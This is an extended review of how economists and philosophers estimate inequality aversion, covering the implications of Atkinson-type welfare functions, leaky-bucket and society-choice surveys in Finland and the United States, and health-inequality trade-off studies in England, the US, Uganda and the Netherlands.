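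This judge accepts a leak of 5 percent, giving up a gain of 1 for one person to prevent a loss of 0.95 for the other, even though the two would have been only 2 percent apart. Accepting even that small a leak over so small a difference requires a very steep schedule of priority, which then applies to large differences as well.

Nebel and Stefánsson extend the problem beyond the Atkinson function, proving a similar result for any function that adds up individual scores and never gives a better-off person's gain more weight than an equal gain to someone worse off. Suppose a unit of well-being is a year of very happy life, and a judge would always refuse to take half a year from one person to give a full year to an equally well-off person. The year from 100 to 101 must then count for less than the half-year from 99.5 to 100. Likewise, the year from 101 to 102 must count for less than the half-year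 before it, which is worth at most half as much as the year from 100 to 101. Each further year counts for less than half of the one before, so even endless extra years add up to less than twice the value of the original half-year. A judge with a milder preference, who refuses to take 0.9 of a year to give one year, must still refuse to take eight years from one person for any gain to another, however large.

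Giving priority only to people below a certain level avoids these implications less than one might expect. A judge who refuses to accept a loss of 0.75 for a gain of 1 at every level up to 100 must still prefer everyone having 75 to half the population having 55 and the other half 1.67 million.

Defenders of such functions can reply that the small-scale preference was a mistake, or that the large-scale verdict is correct. They can also distrust intuitions about numbers of units of well-being, which are hard to picture. Nebel and Stefánsson answer that this last reply undermines any attempt to choose ε. When the philosopher Derek Parfit introduced the prioritarian view, he held that it does not settle how much priority the worse-off should get and that we must use our judgement. If our judgement about such trade-offs is unreliable, nothing supports one value of ε over another.

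Whether a floor seems generous or extreme also depends on what is being distributed. A floor on income sacrifices little well-being if another billion euros does little for a billionaire, but a unit of well-being is equally good for whoever receives it. An ε of 3 may therefore be sensible for income but hard to accept for well-being.

### Showing a judge what the number implies

These consequences can be used to elicit the parameter a second time. The formula for protected income also works backwards. If a judge says that nobody should ever fall below a share s of their income so that one other person can gain, then

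ε = 1 − ln 2 / ln s

A judge who answers 50 percent has an ε of 2, one who answers 80 percent about 4.1, and one who answers 90 percent about 7.6. Asking about several starting incomes also helps to identify the family of functions, since an Atkinson judge protects the same share of each starting income and a Kolm-Pollak judge allows the same absolute loss. Fleurbaey and Zambrano prove that if the protected share is constant across starting incomes, both with one gainer and with two, the function must be Atkinson. If the allowed loss is constant in both cases, the function is Kolm-Pollak, at least above a minimum income.

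They conjecture that the question about sacrifice will produce higher values of inequality aversion than the leaky bucket, because people dislike losses. In the leaky-bucket question the visible loss is the money that leaks away, which counts against the transfer, whereas in the question about sacrifice the visible loss falls on the person who pays, which counts in favour of protection. They have not tested this. If they are right, the same judge will give answers that imply different values and will have to decide which one to revise.

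A judge's ε can also be checked against general principles the judge might accept. Del Campo and colleagues reviewed work that derives a range for ε from such principles. One principle is that cutting a richer person's income by some percentage and raising a poorer person's by the same percentage is an improvement, as long as the richer person does not end up with less than the poorer one. This requires an ε of at least 2. The Finnish judge, with an ε of 0.98, would refuse to cut Ruth's €3,300 by 10 percent to raise Sam's €800 by 10 percent. If that judge finds the principle attractive, he or she must give up either the principle or the 75 percent leak. A weaker version, which uses percentages of the final incomes, requires only an ε of at least 1. Most of the principles in the review point to an ε of 1 or more, and none sets an upper limit.

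There is some evidence that people change their answers when they see the consequences. In *E‐learning and health inequality aversion*, Cookson, Ali and colleagues (2018) gave members of the public in York the seven choices between health programmes that the Dutch survey also used. They randomly assigned people to a paper questionnaire or a spreadsheet with a slider, which immediately showed what each answer meant for total health and for the gap between rich and poor. On paper, 75.9 percent gave answers that put reducing inequality ahead of any gain in total health, compared with 23.3 percent using the spreadsheet. The paper group then watched an animated debate between characters with rival views and answered again, and its share fell to 20.7 percent.

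Aversion remained high, with a median ε of 5.4 with the spreadsheet and 10.9 on paper after the debate. It is harder to tell whether the tools improved people's understanding or merely pushed their answers in another direction. More than a quarter of the spreadsheet group gave answers that favoured the rich, which nobody did on paper, and the slider started at that end of the scale. In the debate, a character labelled "pragmatic" spoke last and longest. With only 59 usable respondents, the experiment mainly shows how unstable the first answers were.

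The spreadsheet also showed consequences only for the two groups in the question. Protected income would show respondents what a value of ε implies in other cases. For a person with 70 years of healthy life ahead, an ε of 5.4 allows a loss of at most about 10 years in exchange for an unlimited gain to one other person, and an ε of 10.9 allows about 5. Someone who can't choose between 5.4 and 10.9 may well have a view on whether the limit should be 10 years or 5.

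### Aversion that depends on how well off the group is

After seeing such consequences, a judge may decide that no single value of the parameter fits every situation. For example, hospitals normally treat the sickest patients first, but in a disaster many first treat those most likely to survive. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) develop a theory in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* in which priority for the worst-off rises or falls as the welfare of the whole group changes.

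The main example is about ventilators. Suppose a weak patient has a 10 percent chance of survival, a strong patient has a 50 percent chance, and a ventilator doubles either patient's chance. If there is only one ventilator, giving it to the strong patient makes the chances 100 and 10 percent, an average of 55. Giving it to the weak patient makes them 50 and 20 percent, which is better for the worse-off patient. Suppose also that the hospital counts welfare below 40 percent as a crisis. In a crisis it maximises the average chance, and otherwise it looks only at the worse-off patient's chance. Whichever state it declares, the result contradicts the declaration. If it declares a crisis, it treats the strong patient, and welfare is the average of 55 percent, which is not a crisis. If it declares normal times, it treats the weak patient, and welfare is that patient's 20 percent chance, which is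 a crisis.

Echenique and colleagues solve this by requiring the welfare level that sets the priority to be the same as the level that results. In their simplest version, welfare v is a mixture of the average chance and the lowest chance, and v itself is the weight on the lowest:

v = (1 − v) × average + v × lowest

so that v = average / (1 + average − lowest).

In a ward with 20 weak patients, 80 strong patients and 70 ventilators, treating the weak first saves 69 people on average and treating the strong first saves 77. The formula gives these options scores of 0.463 and 0.461, so the weak have priority. With 50 ventilators, the averages are 59 and 67 and the scores are 0.424 and 0.427, so the strong have priority. The priority switches at 60 ventilators.

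No fixed ε or κ can reproduce this switch. In both wards, the only choice is whether to give 20 of the ventilators to 20 weak patients or to 20 strong ones, and giving them to the weak means eight fewer expected survivors. The Atkinson and Kolm-Pollak functions add up individual scores, so patients who are treated the same either way don't affect the comparison. An Atkinson judge therefore treats the weak first in both wards if ε is above 1, and the strong first in both if it is below 1.

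Priority for the worst-off may also rise as a group becomes poorer. Echenique and colleagues suggest that one might prefer two incomes of $50,000 to incomes of $95,000 and $25,000, because $25,000 is close to poverty. If every income doubles, nobody is poor, and one might prefer incomes of $190,000 and $50,000 to two incomes of $100,000. No single Atkinson ε fits both choices, because the first requires an ε above about 0.88 and the second requires one below it. No single Kolm-Pollak κ fits both either, because doubling the incomes widens the gap and makes equality more important. A constant κ also rules out any change in priority when everyone's income rises by the same amount.

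In crises, some policies have given the worst off more priority and others have given them less. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Indonesia directed scholarships to its poorest students and grants to schools in its poorest districts. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, staff at a flooded New Orleans hospital evacuated patients who could walk first and the critically ill last. These cases show that people sometimes adjust priority to circumstances, but the policies had many causes and don't reveal anyone's ε. To find out whether a judge's aversion varies in this way, a survey would have to repeat its trade-offs at different levels of welfare, because an ε estimated at a single level can't show whether it would rise, fall or stay the same at others.

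## Surveys about income: leaky transfers and choices between societies

Researchers usually ask about income in one of two ways. They describe a leaky transfer from a richer to a poorer person and ask whether it is worthwhile, or they describe two societies, one richer on average and the other more equal, and ask which is better. A person with a fixed ε should reveal the same value either way, but leaky transfers mostly give values below 1 and choices between societies mostly give values above 1.

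### Leaky transfers among students

Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999), in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, asked groups of students in Australia and Israel leaky-bucket questions. In one question, one person is ten times as rich as another, and a tax takes $1,000 from the richer one. The student says how much has to reach the poorer one for the transfer to be worthwhile. The median ε was between 0.1 and 0.2. If the transfer is small compared with the incomes, a student with an ε in that range would want between $630 and $790 of the $1,000 to arrive. Economists who studied optimal taxes at the time typically assumed much higher values of ε.

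Amiel and colleagues fitted three social welfare functions to the answers. One had constant relative inequality aversion, like the Atkinson function, and another had constant absolute inequality aversion, like the Kolm-Pollak function. The third used the Gini coefficient, the most common measure of income inequality, and it generally fitted best. A Gini-based function weights people by income rank rather than income size. With two people, the standard version gives a dollar to the poorer person three times the weight of a dollar to the richer person, whether their incomes differ by $100 or $100,000. It may have fitted better because the leaks that students tolerated depended less on the gap between two incomes than either of the other functions predicts.

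The economist Christian Seidl (2003) objects to the whole design in *Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets*. He argues that it gave students no way to perceive inequality as the Gini or Atkinson measures define it, and forced them to behave as if they liked inequality. His first argument is somewhat persuasive against the Gini result, because a Gini coefficient depends on everyone's place in a distribution and a question about two people shows only two incomes. It is less persuasive against the Atkinson estimate, because in that function the incomes of people outside the transfer make no difference.

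Seidl's later work shows how easily a respondent could answer a different question from the one the researcher intended. Okun asked how large a leak leaves society no worse off, but a respondent might instead consider how large a leak leaves inequality unchanged. If Ruth, with €3,300 a month, loses €100, then Sam, with €800, would have to lose about €24 to keep their income ratio unchanged, so the leak is more than 100 percent. If the money goes from the richest person in a large society to the second richest, the second has to receive more than the first gave up, so the leak is negative. Lasso de la Vega and Seidl (2007), in *The Impossibility of a Just Pigouvian*, prove that no inequality measure that satisfies the transfer principle always keeps this leak between zero and 100 percent.

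Few people follow that logic. In the experiment reported in *Leaky bucket Paradoxes in income inequality perceptions* (Camacho Cuena, Neugebauer and Seidl, 2004), at most a third of the subjects sometimes answered as the theory predicts. Most of the others seemed to believe that when one person loses income, the other must lose some too for inequality to stay the same. These results concern inequality and not welfare, so they do not invalidate Okun's question. But if a student surveyed by Amiel and colleagues confused the two, that student's answer could not be used to estimate ε.

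### Two questions for the same people

Other surveys ask people to choose between societies, without mentioning a transfer. Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005) asked Swedish students to choose between hypothetical societies in which an imaginary grandchild would live. The more equal society had a lower average income, so choosing it meant giving up some income for equality, as in a leaky transfer. The median ε was between 1 and 2, about ten times the value from Australia and Israel.

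The two groups of students differed in country and background as well as in the question they answered. Pirttilä and Uusitalo avoided this problem by asking the same people both kinds of question. In 2006 they mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 3,000 people in Finland aged 18 to 75. About 45 percent replied, and Pirttilä and Uusitalo reweighted the replies to match the population by sex, age, education and employment.

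The transfer question proposed higher taxes on people with more than €3,300 a month after tax, to be spent on people with less than €800. Respondents read that high earners might work less and that administration would cost money. In one version, they read that of every €100 paid, "only 25 EUR can be spent for the benefit of low-income earners", and were then asked, "Are you still in favour of this proposal?" A respondent with an ε of about 1 would be indifferent. Other respondents read that €50, €6 or €1.50 would reach low earners, which corresponds to an ε of 0.5, 2 or 3.

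The wage question began, "Let us imagine that in wage negotiations two different alternatives are considered." Under the first alternative, a low-paid worker earns €1,570 a month, a worker in the middle €2,340 and a high-paid worker €3,480. These figures were close to actual Finnish wages, though respondents were not told this. The second alternative has a higher average income and larger income differences. In the version for an ε of 1, the three workers earn €1,280, €2,580 and €5,190. Each respondent was given the same ε in both questions.

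| ε set in both questions | Share of each €100 that arrives | For the transfer | Against the transfer | For the more equal wages | Against the more equal wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €50 | 29.6% | 36.3% | 71.7% | 8.2% |
| 1 | €25 | 28.6% | 36.5% | 66.0% | 8.9% |
| 2 | €6 | 23.1% | 45.5% | 60.7% | 12.5% |
| 3 | €1.50 | 23.5% | 44.1% | 58.2% | 18.7% |

The remaining respondents, about a third on the transfer and a quarter on wages, could not say. Even when half the money arrived, opponents of the transfer outnumbered supporters, making up 55 percent of those with an opinion but less than half of all respondents. Pirttilä and Uusitalo conclude that the median ε is below 0.5. On wages, a clear majority preferred the more equal alternative in every version, which implies a median ε above 3.

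Support for the transfer hardly depended on the leak. When the amount that arrived fell from €50 to €1.50, support dropped by only six percentage points. Many respondents were apparently for or against such a transfer however much was lost. Since no version had a leak smaller than 50 percent, the survey cannot show how many opponents would have supported a transfer with a smaller leak or none.

The disagreement between the two questions may be even larger than these medians indicate. Pirttilä and Uusitalo wanted to raise the average wage by 10 percent and widen the spread just enough to make a judge with the stated ε indifferent. In the figures they used, however, the middle wage rises by 10 percent, and the average rises by more because high wages rise much further. A judge with an ε of 1 compares geometric means. In the version meant for that judge, the geometric mean of the three wages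 is about €2,340 in the more equal alternative and €2,580 in the unequal one, so the judge would prefer the unequal one instead of being indifferent. Under the bell-shaped curve that Pirttilä and Uusitalo assumed for the logarithm of wages, the four versions correspond to an ε of about 1.5, 2, 3 and 4. The median ε from the wage question would then be above 4.

Many people gave answers that imply inconsistent values of ε. Of the 1,210 people in the comparison, 505 opposed the transfer, and 320 of these preferred the more equal wages. Both questions tested the same value of ε, so for these 320 people, opposing the transfer puts their own ε below that value and preferring the more equal wages puts it above. Supporters of the transfer were only slightly more likely than opponents to prefer the more equal wages (72 percent compared with 63 percent).

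### An American experiment with real money

A later experiment helps explain the disagreement because it varied some of the features that distinguish the two Finnish questions. In *Who Should Get Money?*, Capozza and Srinivasan (2024) recruited about 4,000 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Each participant saw pairs of people with after-tax incomes between $8,000 and $500,000 and decided how to move money between them. In most versions the people were real, each started with $1,500 from the researchers, and the researchers carried out one decision by one randomly chosen participant. None of the choices mentioned the government.

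Participants chose between a lossless $500 transfer and a larger, leaky one. Suppose a participant is indifferent between the lossless transfer and one that takes $1,375 from the richer person and delivers $625 to the poorer one. The leaky transfer takes $875 more to deliver $125 more, so the equity weight is 7. Four such choices for each pair were enough to locate a participant's switching point.

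On average, ε was 0.34. A judge with that ε values a dollar for someone with twice the income at about 79 cents, and so tolerates a leak of about a fifth. (Capozza and Srinivasan give 66 cents, which is a straight-line approximation.) Between the Finnish incomes of €3,300 and €800, the same judge would tolerate a leak of about 38 percent and would refuse all four versions of the Finnish transfer. Low values from leaky transfers are therefore not limited to Finland or to students.

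About 65 percent of participants gave more weight to poorer people and 35 percent to richer people. Capozza and Srinivasan suggest that some of those who favored richer people wanted to undo existing redistribution, since the incomes they saw were after tax. Republicans and people with above-average incomes gave less priority to the poor, though Republicans as a group still gave them some.

The averages also varied with the design:

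| Version of the experiment | ε |
|---|---|
| A person with $70,000 in every pair, transfer described as a loss for the richer person | 0.37 |
| The same, described as gains for both | 0.51 |
| A person with $500,000 in every pair, described as a loss | 0.10 |
| The same, described as gains | 0.14 |
| Second wave, real money | 0.53 |
| Second wave, hypothetical money | 0.76 |
| Second wave, income brackets shown, participant unaffected | 0.07 |
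| Second wave, income brackets shown, participant possibly affected | 0.46 |

Some of the drop in the version that put a $500,000 person in every pair is an artefact, because the list of choices limited how extreme a participant's weights could be. The difference between 0.53 and 0.07 is harder to dismiss. Participants had nothing to gain in either of those versions, and the most obvious change was that one gave exact incomes and the other gave only brackets. Capozza and Srinivasan recommend a range of 0.3 to 0.6 for policy work, which is narrower than the spread across their own versions.

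### Why the two Finnish questions disagree

A respondent who dislikes change would reject the transfer and choose the more equal wages, because both answers keep Finland roughly as it was. In their review, *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) accept that attachment to the status quo may contribute to the difference between the two methods, but they point out that researchers find a similar difference with quite different wording. The Swedish students were choosing a society for an imaginary grandchild and had no existing arrangement to protect, yet their median was far above that of the students in Australia and Israel.

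People may also object to imposing losses on anyone. The transfer takes money from high earners, while a move to the less equal wages takes it from the low-paid. In the mildest version of the wage question, this move costs the low-paid worker only €30 a month and gives the middle worker €240 more and the high-paid worker €860 more. Even so, 58 percent preferred the more equal wages. This fits Fleurbaey and Zambrano's conjecture that questions about sacrifice produce a higher ε than the leaky bucket.

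The American experiment suggests that the effect is modest. Describing the same outcomes as gains instead of losses raised ε by 0.14 with the $70,000 person in every pair and by a statistically insignificant 0.04 with the $500,000 person. Both increases are far smaller than the gap between an ε of less than 0.5 and one of more than 3. The money in the experiment was a windfall, and the effect might be larger for money that people have earned.

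Respondents' own finances mattered for their views on the transfer but do not explain why so many opposed it. Among Finns in the top tenth of incomes, who would have paid, 10 percent supported it and about 76 percent opposed it. Among those in the bottom tenth, who would have received the money, about 40 percent supported it. But most people were in neither group, and about 40 percent of them opposed the transfer, while about 25 percent supported it. Respondents' potential gains or losses did not significantly predict their answers about wages.

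Beliefs about effort may explain more of the disagreement. The wage question compares only people with jobs, but many people with less than €800 a month have no job. Pirttilä and Uusitalo suggest that Finns may support fair pay and still oppose unconditional transfers to people who are not working. The transfer question also brought work to mind by warning that high earners might work less. According to Schokkaert and Tarroux, respondents across many surveys distinguish income differences due to effort from those due to luck.

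The Finnish data support this up to a point. People who blamed the poor for poverty were more likely to oppose the transfer, but that belief did not significantly predict their views on wages. People who thought hard work explained income differences were more likely to accept unequal wages, but that belief did not predict their views on the transfer. Respondents evidently judged the two cases on different grounds, but these beliefs may not account for the whole difference between the cases. To show that they do, Pirttilä and Uusitalo would need to find that the difference disappears among people who do not blame the poor, and they do not report that comparison.

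Distrust of government could also lower support for the transfer. Only the transfer question relies on the state to collect and spend money, and it tells respondents that at least half will be lost. Respondents told that €98.50 of every €100 will be lost might reasonably conclude that the government should not run the programme. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe American survey experiments in which information about rising inequality made people more concerned about it but barely increased their support for redistribution through the income tax. But prompting people to think about the government affected their support for such policies. Schokkaert and Tarroux add that distrust is less of a problem in Europe.

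Capozza and Srinivasan's participants never had to rely on a government, and their average ε was still only 0.34. Distrust of government can therefore hardly be the main reason that leaky transfers give low values, although it may have added to the opposition in Finland. In a new pre-registration, Capozza and Srinivasan (2025) plan to ask 2,000 Americans to make a simpler choice, between a leaky transfer and no transfer. They will also ask about fairness, trust in government and the effects of taxes on growth, to find out which of these concerns the answers reflect. Participants will answer twice, four weeks apart, to show how stable the values are. The registry entry, *Social Marginal Welfare Weights 2*, lists May 2026 as the planned end date and contains no results.

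The form of the questions matters too. The transfer question emphasises the waste because it states the leak outright. The wage question puts more emphasis on inequality, since the description of the less equal alternative begins with the rise in income differences, while respondents have to work out how much income the more equal alternative gives up. At the same ε, support for the more equal option was 35 to 42 percentage points higher in the wage question than in the transfer question. Raising ε from 0.5 to 3 within a question lowered support by only 6 points for the transfer and 14 for equal wages. Most respondents appear to have reacted to the kind of choice and paid little attention to the numbers.

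Pirttilä and Uusitalo also consider whether the assumption of a constant ε explains the puzzle. They cite an experiment in which subjects were averse to inequality at low incomes and neutral about it at high ones. But this pattern would tend to make the puzzle harder to explain. If aversion were concentrated at low incomes, the transfer question should have produced the higher ε, because it compares €800 with €3,300, while the lowest wage in any version of the wage question is about €1,050.

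The survey also asked about tax and benefit policies and stated what each would cost. One option would raise a typical worker's unemployment benefit by a tenth for about €5 a month in extra tax. Answers to the transfer question significantly predicted views on these policies in seven of ten statistical models, and answers to the wage question did so in nine of ten. Controlling for respondents' political leanings and backgrounds changed the results little. Both questions measure a real attitude to equality, but an estimate of ε from one cannot be applied to the other. Pirttilä and Uusitalo conclude that a universal value of ε is unlikely to exist.

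### Inequality or risk

Choices between societies, like choices behind a veil of ignorance, can make ε look higher than it is because respondents fear that they or a grandchild will end up poor. This fear probably had little influence on the Finnish wage question, since respondents already had a place in the labour market and their own gains or losses did not significantly affect their answers.

Del Campo and colleagues note that Carlsson and co-authors controlled for risk aversion to remove this motive. One way to separate risk aversion from inequality aversion is to fix the grandchild's own income and vary only how unequal everyone else's incomes are. A remaining preference for equality may still be partly selfish, for example because people expect a more equal society to have less crime. In an experiment that Pirttilä and Uusitalo mention, schoolchildren could take a gamble over chocolate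 bars in which every child in the group got the same result, or one in which each child got a separate result. They preferred the shared gamble. Each child faced the same risk either way, so the preference suggests a liking for equality itself.

Beckman, Formby and colleagues (2004), in *Risk, Inequality Aversion and Biases Born of Social Position*, tested leaky transfers under three conditions. Subjects chose for themselves under uncertainty, chose behind a veil of ignorance, or chose with their positions known. They were slightly more willing to take risks when choosing only for themselves than behind the veil. Beckman and colleagues infer that treating inequality aversion as risk aversion does not lead to serious error. But the result could also mean that answers behind a veil reveal little about how people would distribute income between others, since people choose almost the same way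 when nobody else is involved.

Knowing one's position had a larger effect. Subjects who knew theirs paid little attention to how much of the money leaked away, and they disliked gains going to others, whether richer or poorer. Richer American men were the least willing to support transfers that reduced inequality. In Capozza and Srinivasan's experiment, by contrast, a personal stake raised the average from 0.07 to 0.46. Two thirds of the participants in that wave earned less than $60,000, so many would have been the poorer person in any pair that included them.

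Researchers can imitate an impartial position by putting respondents behind a veil of ignorance or by asking them to decide for strangers, as most of Capozza and Srinivasan's participants did. Schokkaert and Tarroux conclude from their review that the two methods give different results. A researcher who wants to know how respondents would distribute income among other people should therefore ask them about other people, since a value from behind the veil is weaker evidence on that question.

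### Values across studies

For use in climate policy, Del Campo and colleagues collected 435 estimates of ε from 24 studies, some from surveys and others inferred from actual policies. Most values lay between 1 and 2 when people or governments had to consider a whole income distribution or tax system. Values were usually below 1 for transfers between particular people or countries, including foreign aid. They found little support for values above 3. Hypothetical and real choices gave similar results. Only the Finnish survey gave an estimate of zero or below.

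Del Campo and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on whether people can identify the losers. A new tax system has no single donor, whereas a leaky transfer takes money from a particular person. The largest exception, a 2009 survey by Atkinson and co-authors, supports their view because it named no donor or recipient. It asked about the distribution of income across the world and found values between 2 and 3, although studies of aid between rich and poor countries find much lower values.

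Tax schedules provide a different kind of evidence, because values are inferred from policy instead of from answers to questions about inequality. One method calculates which ε would make the existing schedule optimal, given how much taxes discourage work. Another assumes that the schedule demands an equal sacrifice of well-being from every taxpayer. Under that assumption a proportional tax implies an ε of exactly 1, and any progressive tax implies a higher one, regardless of what voters think. The two methods can give very different values. Capozza and Srinivasan compared their participants with weights that an earlier study had derived from the American tax schedule by the first method. They found the participants three to six times as favourable to the poor, which puts the schedule's ε at about 0.1. They attribute roughly half of the difference to the greater political influence of people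 with high incomes. By contrast, *What Do Policies Value?* (2026) infers the priorities behind Mexico's PROGRESA antipoverty programme from how it ranked households and how much each stood to benefit, and finds them similar to those that Mexican residents reported in a survey.

Foreign aid raises a similar problem. In reports on aid projects in several poor countries, the average loss was 79 percent. Del Campo and colleagues calculate an ε of 0.5 to 0.7 from projects in which a single country financed education in Zambia and about nine tenths of the money failed to arrive. Their calculation treats the actual leak as the tolerated leak. But if a donor did not know about the losses, its giving reveals nothing about its ε, and a donor that knew and kept giving may have been willing to accept even larger losses.

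The difference between transfers and distributions matters for climate policy. If the United States regards emissions cuts as a transfer to developing countries, the evidence on aid suggests an inequality aversion below 1, which lowers the country's estimated social cost of carbon and weakens the case for cutting emissions. The 2009 survey suggests a value of 2 or 3 if the United States instead regards them as a choice about the world's income distribution.

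## Trade-offs between groups' health

Nobody can take a healthy year from one person and give it to another, so researchers who study health cannot use the leaky bucket directly. Most of them instead ask people to compare two programmes that both improve health, one with a larger total gain and the other with a larger gain for the less healthy group. Economists call this the *benefit trade-off* task.

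Robson and colleagues used this task in the English survey, with the richest fifth of the population starting at 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth at 62. Programme A always adds seven years for the richest fifth and three for the poorest. Programme B adds three for the richest, while its gain for the poorest falls from eight years to two over the seven choices. B is therefore better than A for both total health and equality in the first choice, but worse for both groups in the last.

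Neither programme makes anyone worse off than they are now. Respondents may have rejected leaky transfers of income partly because they disliked imposing losses, but that is no reason to reject either programme here.

### Four medians from two answers

Researchers have put the same seven choices to people in several countries. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) surveyed 965 Americans online, of whom 440 gave a usable set of answers. *Incorporating Concern for Health Equity Into Resource Allocation Decisions* (Yang, Katumba and colleagues, 2022) interviewed 168 people face to face in Uganda's Central region. In the Dutch study by Robson and colleagues, 1,101 adults completed the task, and the researchers kept 472 after checking the quality of their answers.

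| | England | United States | Uganda | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents in the analysis | 244 | 440 | 165 | 472 |
| Healthy years at the start, worse-off and better-off group | 62 and 74 | 58 and 72 | 60 and 68 | 62 and 74 |
| Extra years for the worse-off that make up for four fewer for the better-off (median) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Median ε | 10.95 | 9.1 | 14.7 | 5.36 |
| Equity weight at the starting levels | 6.9 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 2.6 |

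The median respondents in England, the United States and Uganda all gave the same answer. They chose B when it gave the worse-off group four extra years, but chose A when B gave that group only three. The median values of ε differ only because the starting levels differ, and the researchers had to guess some of those. Shimamoto and colleagues had no American figures for healthy life expectancy by income, so they assumed a gap two years wider than the English one. Yang and colleagues based the spacing between their Ugandan groups on estimates for Malawi. Uganda's median ε of 14.7 therefore doesn't show that Ugandans care more about health inequality than Americans do. The median κ, 0.15 per year in England and 0.1 in the United States, also depends on the starting levels.

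These three medians all come from the last answer on the list with a finite ε, so 10.95 is the highest finite value that the English task can produce. A list with finer steps can produce higher values, as one did in an earlier study. McNamara, Holmes and colleagues (2019), in *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, reviewed 15 British studies and found estimates ranging from no aversion to an ε of 28.9. The highest comes from interviews that Paul Dolan and Aki Tsuchiya conducted with 130 people in York. Robson and colleagues point out that this study used half-year steps, which let respondents express more extreme views. They also suggest that people may give more egalitarian answers to an interviewer than to a web page, and that it may matter that the York respondents had not seen the animated debate that the English survey used to make people think more carefully.

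### What a large ε means for health

An ε of 10 would be absurd for income. If the English median were applied to the Finnish incomes of €3,300 and €800 a month, one euro for the poorer person would count as much as 5.5 million euros for the richer one. The same ε gives a weight of only about 7 for 74 and 62 healthy years. The weight is the ratio of the two amounts, raised to the power ε, and that ratio is 1.19 for the healthy years, compared with more than 4 for the incomes.

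| ε | Equity weight between 62 and 74 healthy years | Equity weight between €800 and €3,300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 70 |
| 5.36 | 2.6 | 2,000 |
| 10.95 | 6.9 | 5.5 million |

A judge would need an ε of about 8 to reach a weight of 4.1 between the two health groups. The Dutch median weight of 2.6 means tolerating a leak of 61 percent, almost exactly Okun's own limit of 60, even though the Dutch median ε is much higher than Okun's 0.42. But Okun accepted that leak between families whose incomes stood at nine to one, while the median Dutch respondent accepted it between groups only 12 years apart.

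The amount a judge would give up for full equality shows the same thing. With an ε of 1, a judge would give up 21 percent of the average of the two Finnish incomes. With an ε of 10.95, the judge would give up 2.6 of the average 68 healthy years, or less than 4 percent. Hurley, Mentzakis and Walli-Attaei (2019), in *Inequality Aversion in Income, Health, and Income-related Health*, made this comparison with actual Canadian distributions and found that an ε of 3.27 implies giving up 56 percent of average income but only 0.8 percent of average healthy life expectancy.

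The York estimate of ε, 28.9, also looks less extreme when expressed as an equity weight. Dolan and Tsuchiya asked about unskilled workers with a life expectancy of 73 years and professionals with one of 78. At those life expectancies, an ε of 28.9 gives a weight of about 6.8, very close to the English weight of 6.9. McNamara and colleagues applied the same ε to the wider English gap of 62 to 74 years and got a weight of 166.

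Across these studies, the gap between the groups ranged from 5 to 14 years, but the median weight was close to 7 each time, except among the Dutch. With a fixed ε, the weight would change with the groups' levels. An ε of 10.95 implies a weight of 6.9 when the groups are at 62 and 74, but only 2.1 when they are at 73 and 78. The samples and methods also differed, so the similarity could partly be a coincidence. But Shimamoto and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may pay little attention to starting levels or to the size of the gap. If so, people are judging the gains described to them, and an ε calculated from one gap would not reliably predict how they would judge another.

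### Answers that never change

The American median conceals a sharp division. Of the 440 people with usable answers, 132 chose programme A all seven times and 154 chose programme B all seven times. Only 35 gave the median answer. The English respondents were less divided, and the Dutch respondents who passed the quality checks much less so:

| Priority implied by the answers | England | United States | Uganda | Netherlands |
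|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the better-off | 15.6% | 32.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Counts only the total | 2.9% | 1.4% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Gives the worse-off extra weight | 51.0% | 20.7% | 79.4% | 73.1% |
| Counts only the worst-off | 3.6% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Would hold back even the worst-off for equality | 27.0% | 40.9% | 20.0% | 13.8% |

Choosing the same option in all seven questions implies an unusual view. Someone who always chooses A prefers it even in the first question, where it produces less total health and a wider gap between the groups. Someone who always chooses B prefers it even in the last question, where both groups would live fewer healthy years than under A. A respondent could sincerely hold either view, but could also have picked the same option each time without considering the questions.

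The Dutch study gives some reason to suspect that some respondents were clicking through without considering the questions. Robson and colleagues tested whether respondents could read a graph and understood the task, timed them, and looked for contradictory answers, then sorted them into three quality levels. Only 26 percent of the lowest group gave answers that fitted any of the categories, compared with 86 percent of the highest. Among those in the lowest group whose answers did fit, 18 percent always favoured A and 20 percent always favoured B, compared with 1 and 5 percent in the highest group.

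Time spent on the task also mattered in the American survey. Among the 104 people who took at least 15 minutes beyond the length of the introductory video, the median ε was 4.45, an equity weight of 2.6, the same as the Dutch median. Slower respondents may differ from others in more than their attention, but the match suggests that careless answers explain part of the gap between weights of 7 and 2.6.

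Screening can also make a sample less representative. The Dutch researchers dropped more than half of the people who completed the survey, and these people tended to be older, poorer and less educated. Reweighting the rest by age, sex and education corrects for this only if the people who failed the checks would have agreed, on reflection, with similar people who passed. That assumption has some support, because age, income and education did not significantly predict how averse to inequality the remaining respondents were. In Uganda, interviewers decided who understood the questions well enough to take part. Almost everyone they interviewed then gave consistent answers, and nobody favoured the better-off.

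### Poor health and poverty

In the English, American and Ugandan surveys, the group with worse health is also the poorest fifth of the population. A respondent who chooses programme B may want to help people with short lives, or may want to help poor people and see better health as one way to do so. A health agency would need to know which motive respondents have, because some people in poor health are rich.

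In the British studies, benefits to the worse off received much more weight when researchers compared social classes or income groups than when they compared people without such labels. McNamara and colleagues' review reports weights of about 7 to 10 with these labels. In two studies without them, an extra benefit for someone who would die at 60 counted 1.37 and 1.55 times as much as one for someone who would die at 80. But all four benefit trade-off studies in the review named social groups, while the studies based on choices between detailed profiles, or on how many patients of one kind are worth one of another, did not. The review therefore can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the method.

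The two studies that found no aversion show how much the results depend on the question asked. In Leicester, 92 percent of respondents said that a rich person with a life expectancy of 85 and a poor person with one of 70 should have equal priority for treatment. This may reflect a belief that hospitals should not discriminate between patients, which is compatible with wanting a smaller gap in life expectancy. The other study asked people to choose between detailed profiles and found that they gave someone who would die at 60 a weight of 0.94 relative to someone who would die at 80. McNamara and colleagues list both studies with an implied ε of 1, but a weight of 1 corresponds to an ε of 0.

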